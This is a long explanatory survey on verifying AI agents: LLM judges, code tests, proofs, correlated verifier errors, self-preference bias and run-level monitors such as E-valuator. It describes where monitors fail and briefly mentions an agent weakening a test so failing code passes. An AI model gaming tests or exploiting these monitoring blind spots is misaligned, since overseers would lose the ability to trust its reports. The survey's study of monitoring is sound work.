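*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues) tested more recent judges in August 2026 on 931 runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across 30 combinations of judge design and model. A simple design that showed the model up to 48 screenshots matched or beat most of the elaborate ones. For the 205 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark whose rules read the state of the apps, the published rates let readers calculate how many errors of each kind the verifiers made.

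| Verifier | Failed runs accepted, of 127 | Successful runs rejected, of 78 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 1 | 10 | 94.6% |
| Simple judge, GPT-5-mini | 11 | 5 | 92.2% |
| Simple judge, GPT-5.2 | 4 | 19 | 88.8% |
| Simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 18 | 5 | 88.8% |

The rules are again the most reliable when they accept a run, but they reject far fewer good runs than the web benchmarks' rules did. The best model judge's accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of theirs, but it mostly errs by accepting bad runs, while the rules mostly err by rejecting good ones. A shop that worries more about wrong payments than unnecessary reviews would therefore prefer the rules, even if both were equally accurate.

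The last two rows have the same accuracy but different errors. GPT-5.2 rejected a quarter of the successful runs, while Qwen accepted 18 failed runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the hardest cases for the older judge designs. In those cases, judges using GPT-5-mini often relied too heavily on the final screenshot and overlooked evidence that the agent had finished earlier. Judges using Qwen tended to ignore a constraint, such as a request for the *nearest* car park, or to accept partly finished work.

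### Tests for software that agents write

When an agent writes software, a verifier can run the code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the developers of Anthropic's coding agent do this. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and also reviews it. Osmani recommends three kinds of test, which differ in where the standard of correctness comes from.

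*End-to-end tests* check whether a user can do what they want to do in the running application. A test might put an item in a cart, check out and wait for the confirmation page. Tests of individual functions can all pass even when the checkout button doesn't work.

*Property tests* check a general statement that should always be true. A library generates thousands of inputs to look for a counterexample. One common property is that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. At the kettle shop, repeating a refund request after a lost connection should never pay the customer twice. Osmani values these tests because the inputs do not share the bias of the agent that wrote the code.

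*Differential tests* use an older system as the standard. The team runs both versions on the same inputs, and any difference is either a bug or a change that should be on the approved list. This works well when the new software should behave like the old, particularly if the written specification is out of date. But a mistake that both versions share will not show up.

A fault that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of escaping a test of 5,000 randomly generated inputs. Gaynor explains in *Is it correct?* that such misses matter most for security, where an attacker will look for exactly the input that the tests left out. For most software, developers therefore check expected uses with ordinary tests and guard against attacks with more demanding methods.

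The agent must also be unable to change the test. Anthropic's *give claude a feedback loop* advises developers to save a test that exposes the bug before asking the agent for a fix, and to block edits to test files while the agent works. Otherwise, the agent could make a failing test pass by weakening it.

Some requirements can't be written as tests. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominently", so Matsakis lets an agent judge whether the requirement is met but makes the agent write an evidence file. The file lists the inputs the agent relied on, such as particular functions and tests, and explains why they satisfy the requirement. Whenever the code changes, a program confirms that the file exists and that its inputs are still accurate. The program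 does not check the explanation, which is in ordinary language.

An evidence file can therefore pass with poor reasoning, but it will fail if it goes out of date. If the kettle shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, every file that listed the old policy as an input would fail, and an agent would have to reconsider the judgement. Other agents can also reread the explanations later and find mistakes that the first agent missed. Matsakis calls this a correctness ratchet, although a later agent that disagrees with an earlier one may be wrong.

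More of the requirements can be proved, but proof takes time. Matsakis expects developers to skip it whenever a mistake would be less trouble than the proof.

### What a proof is about

The main objections to program proofs are decades older than AI agents. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would give this attention to proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. They also pointed out that requirements start out informal while a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal and no proof can cover it.

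Proof checkers have largely answered the first objection, since a computer can check a long proof that nobody reads. Some people therefore think the chain of trust can end with proof checking. The objection about requirements still applies. In the Paris example, the traveller wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the system checked a weaker condition.

*Program Verification: The Very Idea* (Fetzer, 1988) objects that although a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine that follows stated rules, only evidence can show whether a physical computer follows those rules. For most software this gap is small, because processors rarely make mistakes. In Lean4Agent, however, a language model executes the plan, and language models make mistakes often. Any assurance from the proof therefore depends much more on the assumption that each step will succeed than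 it would on a similar assumption about a processor.

Defenders of formal methods can accept both objections and still prefer a specification to a judge's opinion of each run, because a short specification is easier to inspect than a long run. The approval rule for refunds fits on one line. A manager who has never read code could go through the five runs in the table above, notice the two $80 refunds and have the rule corrected before the agent handles any requests. The correction would then apply to every later run. Any mistake the manager misses would also affect every later run, but because a fixed rule repeats the same mistake, one complaint can expose it.

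This reply is weaker when the specification is long, and De Millo, Lipton and Perlis warned that a real system's specification can be about as large as the system itself. In Lean4Agent's main experiments, the model wrote 1,460 conditions for 12 plans with 165 steps in all, or about 120 conditions per plan. Wang, Huang and colleagues inspected every condition by hand and found 36 that were wrong, all because they were too weak. Correcting them did not change whether any plan passed, but a proof checker is unlikely to expose such mistakes, because a weaker requirement is easier to satisfy.

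## Whether the verifier shares the agent's errors

The kettle shop could add a second judge to catch faults that its first judge misses. The second judge helps less if the two tend to miss the same faults. Their errors are independent if knowing that one judge missed a fault does not change the probability that the other missed it.

Suppose each of two verifiers misses a share m of all faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of faults that both miss is then

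m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each verifier misses 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for verifiers with different miss rates m₁ and m₂:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

| Each verifier misses | Correlation | Both miss |
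|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 0 | 6.3% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 1.5% |

A pair of accurate verifiers with correlated errors can miss fewer faults than a pair of poor ones with independent errors, as the last two rows show. A second verifier also adds false alarms. If each verifier independently flags 5% of sound runs and the shop investigates any run that either one flags, it will investigate 9.75% of its sound runs.

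Separate programs can also fail together. Two judges from different companies will both approve a late refund if they read the same wrong delivery date. Engineers met this problem long before language models, in systems that run several versions of a program and let them vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had programmers at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the one million test inputs, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem.

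An agent and its verifier can share errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20% of its runs, and its verifier missed 10% of mistakes in a test on other agents' work. Based on that test, 2% of runs should contain an uncaught mistake. But if the verifier misses 40% of this agent's mistakes, the true figure is 8%, and the test could not have revealed this because it only used other agents' work.

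### Do models accept their own mistakes?

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. One model, the solver, answers a question, and a verifier accepts or rejects the answer. After a rejection, the solver tries again. With enough attempts, the share of final answers that are right approaches the verifier's precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues therefore define

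verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy.

Some invented figures show why a verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to its gain.

| Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Verifier's accuracy | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 86% | 27 points |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 70% | 9 points |
| 95% | 98% | 60% | 95% | 2 points |

The verifier in the last row has the highest accuracy, mainly because most of the answers it accepts were already right. It still accepts most of the wrong answers, so it adds very little.

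Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when they checked answers from another family (a different series of models). More accurate models were more likely than less accurate ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's, even when the two models came from different families.

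Some models may gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a Qwen3 answer still contains a mistake, the model has probably already checked its work once and missed it.

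One weakness of the comparison between families is that when a strong model checks other families' answers, many come from weaker models, which leave more room for improvement and may make more obvious mistakes. In mathematics, some models' errors are easier to catch than others'. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Each model then checked all the solutions, including its own. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may not reflect leniency towards itself. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch, including Claude.

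The weaker verifiers among the 29 in this study approved almost every step. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of wrong steps and Llama 3.3 70B about 10%, while both approved more than 97% of correct ones. Even if their errors were independent, Llama would miss about 90% of the wrong steps that Claude missed.

Pandit and colleagues are optimistic that checking is easier than solving, because models generally judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had solved correctly. This is a low standard, since a verifier that approved every step would be right on exactly the share of steps that the solver got right.

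In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six small open models, then had all six models check them. Each verifier worked in a fresh conversation and did not know which model had written the answer. Because every verifier judged the same mistakes, the analysis could account for some verifiers being more lenient overall and some models' mistakes being harder to spot.

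All six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own comparable wrong answers.

A model might do this because it favours text in its own style, or because it would make the same mistake again. Jin and colleagues found support for the second explanation. When models answered the question again without seeing their original wrong answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of written medical answers, judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

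Precise criteria do not prevent self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges whether code met requirements that a program could check by running tests. Most judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Since no rate can exceed 100%, it can have wrongly passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures, and the ratio is high partly because that rate is so low. On a second benchmark, with simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a clear bias.

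### What carries over to agents

These results come from question answering, medical images, mathematics and short pieces of code, where a verifier often has to solve the problem again to check the answer. An agent's record can make checking much easier. A verifier only has to compare two numbers to notice that the agent paid $400 for a $40 kettle, even if it would have made the same mistake. Shared errors are likely to matter more when the verifier has to interpret a policy or decide whether a customer's claim needs checking.

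When the same model acted as both agent and judge at Mohammadi's support desk, the judge missed 7 of 13 failures, but these failures also differed in kind from the planted faults it had caught. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from coding and tool use. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

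In one test, models wrote software changes and rated whether they were correct. The researchers compared the ratings with test results using AUROC, here the probability that a working change gets a higher rating than a broken one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its change in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. Models showed much less of this bias, or none, when rating work by other models or people. A developer who tests a judge only on others' work will therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own.

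Using a new conversation is an easy improvement, and in this test a better judge could have added little to it. In Jin and colleagues' study, every verifier already worked in a new conversation, and the problem remained. The coding models may have been better at recognising a broken change once it no longer looked like their own, whereas the medical models often misread the image again.

Agents often use a verdict to decide what to do next, so one mistaken approval can affect the rest of the run. Jin and colleagues simulated this by having models revise their answers over five rounds using their own feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct.

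### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often learn from similar data, so they may share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

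Comparing two models' answers does not reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is from the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If these were 50% and 60%, the models would give the same wrong answer in 30% of the cases where at least one was wrong.

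Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for shared developers and, where known, shared designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) by comparing 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Both studies measured the trend toward shared errors mainly on multiple-choice questions and in models available by early 2025, so they do not show that it holds for today's agents.

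Two verifiers can share fewer errors even as the correlation between their errors rises. Suppose two early verifiers each miss 20% of faults with a correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.6. The share of faults that both miss falls from 8.8% to 3.1%, so the newer pair is safer overall. But when one of the newer verifiers misses a fault, the other also misses it 62% of the time, up from 44% for the early pair.

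More recent models still fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 gave a wrong answer to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, which suggests that nearly every model fails on some of the same problems. Some of the 17 could also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make correct answers look wrong.

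Adding judges therefore brings diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more such judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel. Some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because the reference labels are majority votes among 100 people on sentences that people often interpret differently.

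Correlations also vary greatly with the task and the measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the same two model families. Some correlation is expected in forecasting errors, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. A low correlation on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that two models will work well as agent and verifier on another.

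### Changing the model, the evidence or the method

Asking the same model several times is easy but does little to correct errors it makes consistently. In Pandit and colleagues' study, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts barely improved a small model's verdicts, while letting the model reason for longer helped far more. Voting also failed at Mohammadi's support desk.

A verifier from a different model family is a better choice, but the benefit depends on what it replaces. Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage over models that check their own answers. The advantage is smaller when a team that already uses an outside judge adds another. On one mixture of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. If verifiers' misses were correlated to the same degree, two judges that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 5.8% of faults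 if they came from one family and 5.1% if they came from two.

Gorbett and colleagues found that using different model families helped even less reliably. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that a vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than their diversity.

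Different evidence can help even if the model stays the same. A second model that reads the warehouse's wrong delivery date will repeat the first one's mistake, but the original judge could catch it by reading the courier's tracking record. The verdict has to depend on the new evidence, though. In a test by Jin and colleagues, seeing the correct medical image did little to help verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one, the verifiers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones.

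Their own remedy, *MirageCheck*, changes the method and keeps the same model:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer.
2. It writes a neutral question about a visible detail that would distinguish the two answers.
3. In a fresh conversation, it answers that narrower question from the image alone.
4. It keeps its approval of the original answer only if this observation supports it.

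This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also judged the image without seeing the original answer. An earlier, simpler version withdrew approval from 24% of wrongly accepted answers, but also from 12% of correctly accepted ones. The kettle shop could similarly ask a model only for the delivery date in the courier's record and have a program count the days, instead of asking the model whether the refund was right.

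When the agent writes code, the judge can run the tests instead of predicting whether they will pass. Running them would have settled the cases in Pombal and colleagues' coding test. Changing the method helps less if both checks start from the same mistaken requirement, such as a misreading of the shop's 30-day limit.

The shop can measure how much two verifiers' errors overlap by testing both on the same labelled faults. If each misses 10% of 200 faults, they should have about 2 misses in common if their errors are independent and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. The test set should include real mistakes by the shop's own agent, because the verifiers may share blind spots that planted faults do not expose.

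Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no labels. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three datasets, this test could prove that at least 2% to 11% of the statements both models accepted were false. The true figure was 8% to 37%. The test cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

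## From correct steps to a correct run

Even a verifier that is rarely wrong about a single step can often be wrong about a whole run. Suppose an agent takes n steps and makes an error in a share e of them. If checks catch a share c of the errors, and the agent repairs every error they catch, the share of runs that end free of error is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

Without checks, an agent with a 2% error rate per step completes 36% of 50-step runs without an error. Checks that catch 90% of errors lower the rate to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of runs are then free of errors.

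False alarms add up in the same way. If the verifier wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, the share of fully correct runs that it interrupts at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A verifier with a false-alarm rate of 3% per step interrupts 78% of correct 50-step runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.1% per step.

The same arithmetic gives how long a run an agent can complete at a given success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that if an agent has a constant accuracy of p per step, its success rate falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. At 98% accuracy, half of 34-step runs succeed. At 99.8%, half of 346-step runs do, so removing nine tenths of the errors allows runs about ten times as long.

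These figures depend on four assumptions, any of which can fail: every error lies in a particular step, it is visible when that step happens, errors are independent, and the agent repairs every error the verifier catches.

### Clustered errors and failed repairs

Errors may cluster in hard tasks. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.5% per step on half of its tasks and 3.5% on the other half. The average is still 2%, but 47% of 50-step runs are now free of error without any checks, because most of the errors occur in the hard tasks.

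It is difficult to tell how errors accumulate within a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, concluding that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot establish that the risk falls either. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so the runs still going are mostly on easy tasks, and the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task.

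Some models do worse on long tasks than the simple formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their errors. This cannot fully explain the gap, because the formula already treats a single failure as fatal. The longer tasks must also have had harder steps, or the agent must have become less accurate. Across all ten models, however, average success on long tasks was 50.5%, well above the 34% the formula predicts from their average on short ones. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reasonably calls independent errors a "useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

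Catching an error does not ensure its repair. Wang and colleagues used a Claude model to analyse 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs, but no response removed it. Because all these runs had failed, they cannot show how often repair works. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, including successful ones. A model drafted the labels, and people reviewed and finalised them. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

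The c in the formula is therefore the catch rate multiplied by the repair rate. If a verifier catches 90% of errors but the agent repairs only half of those, 58% of 50-step runs are free of error, compared with 90% when the agent repairs every error caught.

### An action that no step contains

A check on each action has nothing to examine when the agent leaves an action out. Sometimes a later step exposes the gap, as when Mohammadi's step judge flagged refunds issued without an eligibility check. The omission is harder to catch if no later action prompts a check for it.

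*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studies this problem on τ²-bench. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, an agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and confirm that the change worked. A guard that runs only when the agent tries to change an account may never run. PolicyGuide instead turns the policy into a graph of required steps and records how far each request has progressed. Before the agent answers a customer's message, the verifier gives it the earliest step still missing.

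| Safeguard, GPT-5.4 as agent and verifier | Telecom tasks completed in all four attempts | Runs with the right result and the required order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 18% |
| Check on each account change | 20% | 13% |
| PolicyGuide | 61% | 56% |

PolicyGuide also coaches the agent, so better checking does not account for the whole gain. But remembering the position in the procedure seems to matter. On 40 telecom tasks, the agent completed 68% when the verifier had the graph and 35% when the same verifier had only the policy text. On retail tasks, where the policy rarely prescribes the order of steps, PolicyGuide's gain was small and not statistically significant.

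Model judges are also poor at noticing when something is missing from a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on transcripts of medical consultations and notes with one planted error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a note with added or altered content from its intact version, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was an omission. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in simpler tests, where marking the places with missing content helped considerably.

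To find gaps in a real note, a verifier can list the facts that the transcript establishes and check the note for each one. Two methods did this, and the more sensitive one flagged 37% of notes with omissions and 6% of intact notes. The kettle shop could similarly list the required actions and check the record for each one. This should be easier because its list would be shorter and more definite than the contents of a consultation, although Fox and colleagues did not test agents.

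### Permitted steps that break a rule together

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. None of the purchases is faulty in itself, since whichever one comes last breaks the daily limit.

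Kurady and colleagues' conclusion that better step checks cannot detect such violations applies only to checks that examine one step at a time. A gate that keeps a running total, like the kettle shop's corrected refund rule, can block the third purchase. But the total must cover every relevant purchase. If the agent uses two accounts, or two agents buy at the same time, each separate total may stay below $250.

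*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable failure in a working agent. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent took actions that were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked their combined effect eliminated the problem.

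Even a verifier that remembers the whole run cannot check some rules. Pandey and colleagues consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect which times it offers. If it offers Tuesday, it might have done so whatever the reasons were, so the run is consistent with the rule. The same is true of every other run taken alone, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can never flag one. Nine language models approved almost every individual action in such a violation, but flagged the violation when they saw two runs with the same free times, different private reasons and different offers.

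A tester can create such pairs by changing only the private reasons in a calendar. A model's answers also vary by chance, so the tester has to compare many runs.

### An early mistake that later steps inherit

Zhao and colleagues describe a coding agent that had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2, its command to enter the project's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the site in the wrong place. Its later steps would have been sensible in the right folder, and the problem first became visible at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

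This delay is typical of the 1,184 failed runs in their data. The median decisive error came at step 7, the runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and visible evidence appeared at about step 16. Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause, at 31%.

Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict from partial runs whether recovery was already impossible. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery became impossible. The agents used models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

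Errors made early in a run can be hard to find even after the run has failed. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed coding runs, located errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run only 19% to 26% of the time, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle.

Checking later steps may not catch a mistake that was missed early on. A judge that accepts the wrong folder at step 2 will probably accept it at steps 3 to 22 as well, so the extra verdicts add little. Listing the folder's contents once would be more useful than judging the 20 steps that depend on it.

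### A sound step that new information makes wrong

In another of Kurady and colleagues' invented cases, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer whose losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the agent correctly sends the application for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but nothing repeats the check and the insurer issues the quote.

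The agent's approval was justified at the time. The remedy is to repeat the check on the latest figures just before the insurer commits itself. If the second document arrives after that, no gate could have used it, and the insurer can only correct the result.

Sometimes the deciding fact already exists but never reaches the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) covers cases where tool responses omit facts the policy depends on, such as whether a file is confidential. The verifier then needs its own access to the organisation's records.

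### E-valuator: a limit on false alarms over a whole run

A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for one test can be far too high when a monitor repeats the test throughout a run. *Who Drifted* (2026) found this in a related task, monitoring a stream of evaluation results for change. A standard test with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 75% in another.

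Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator to control the rate for the whole run. It treats a verifier's successive scores as evidence about whether the final output will be correct:

1. Developers collect finished runs, with the verifier's score after each step and a label for whether the final output was correct. They split the runs into two halves.
2. On one half, they train a simple classifier for each step t. From the scores S₁ to Sₜ, it estimates gₜ, the probability that the run will succeed.
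3. They convert this estimate into a test statistic, Mₜ, which rises as the scores look more like those of failing runs.
4. In the other half, they take only the successful runs, record the highest value of M in each, and use these peaks to set a threshold.
5. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm the first time Mₜ exceeds the threshold.

The test statistic is the ratio

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

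where p₀ is the probability density of the scores in failing runs and p₁ their density in successful runs. If π is the share of runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

Mₜ ≈ (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after four steps the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of success. Then M₄ = 4 × 1.5 = 6, so these scores are about six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

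To set the threshold, developers choose a false-alarm limit α and a risk δ that the calibration runs will turn out to be misleading. They sort the peaks of the n successful runs from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

Pr[Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ.

Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, at most a fraction α of successful runs will ever trigger an alarm. This guarantee holds for runs of any length because the threshold depends on each run's peak.

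The threshold half must contain at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, or the monitor will never raise an alarm. With α and δ both at 5%, that is 59 runs. If 60% of runs succeed, the developers need about 200 labelled runs across both halves. Lowering α to 1% with the same δ raises the minimum to 299 successful runs in the threshold half. New runs must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the shop has to calibrate again if it changes its agent, its verifier or the kinds of request it handles.

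Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions, and it stayed within the limit on all of them. The table shows the results for HotpotQA with a limit of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Ratio M with a theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
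| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The theoretical threshold, a variant of the rule of raising an alarm at 1/α, would be valid if the developers knew the two densities exactly. With estimated densities, its false-alarm rate slightly exceeded the limit. E-valuator can also save computation by stopping runs early. On one mathematics dataset, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

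A limit of 40% would be far too loose for most teams. If 5% of runs fail, the E-valuator rates in the table imply that only about 12% of alarms would flag a run that actually fails. A stricter limit reduces false alarms but also misses more failing runs, and the guarantee sets no minimum share of failing runs that must be caught. That share depends on the verifier, and the verifiers in these tests were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

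The guarantee also does not cover whether the steps were correct, because the labels are based only on the final output. A refund to the right customer without an identity check counts as a success, so an alarm about the missing check would count as a false alarm. The limit on false alarms is an average over all successful runs, and unusual but correct requests may trigger them more often. If the agent continues after an alarm, the guarantee does not cover the rest of the run.

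A simpler method may work just as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw score. On mathematics problems, the two caught similar shares of wrong solutions under comparable guarantees, and the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier. The table above shows a large gap, but the verifiers and tasks differed, so the value of combining past scores probably depends on how much of their information the latest score already contains. The speed comparison is imperfect because it covers only the failures that each method caught.

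### What the verifier has to remember

Approving every step can establish a claim about a whole run if the claim holds at the start and a gate blocks every action that would break it. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this for procedures, showing that an ideal verifier keeps a run valid if and only if it intervenes before every action that could be the first departure from the procedure. Their own system falls short of this ideal because it does not run before every action, its model can misjudge a step, and the agent can ignore its advice.

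What the verifier must remember depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the verifier needs | When it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes to the original payment method | The proposed refund and the order | Before each refund |
| The agent verifies customers before opening their accounts | A record of completed checks | Before opening an account |
| Spending stays within $250 a day | A running total across all accounts and agents | Before each purchase |
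| The customer's losses are below the limit when the insurer commits | The latest total, taken from the original documents | Just before the commitment |
| The agent does everything the customer asked | A list of unfinished requests and the final state | At the end of the run |
| Private reasons do not affect the times offered | Several runs that differ only in those reasons | After comparing the runs |

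When the verifier needs memory, the agent's own summaries are a poor substitute for the original record. Kurady and colleagues give the example of a file that is summarized several times, until a large loss "under investigation" becomes simply a loss of $180,000. The figure is still correct, but the file no longer shows that the matter is unresolved.

Some failures can be detected earlier if the requirement includes a deadline. "The agent will reply to the customer" cannot fail while the run continues, but "the agent will reply within an hour" fails once an hour passes without a reply. A program can detect that immediately and pass the case to a person, even if the agent never takes another step.

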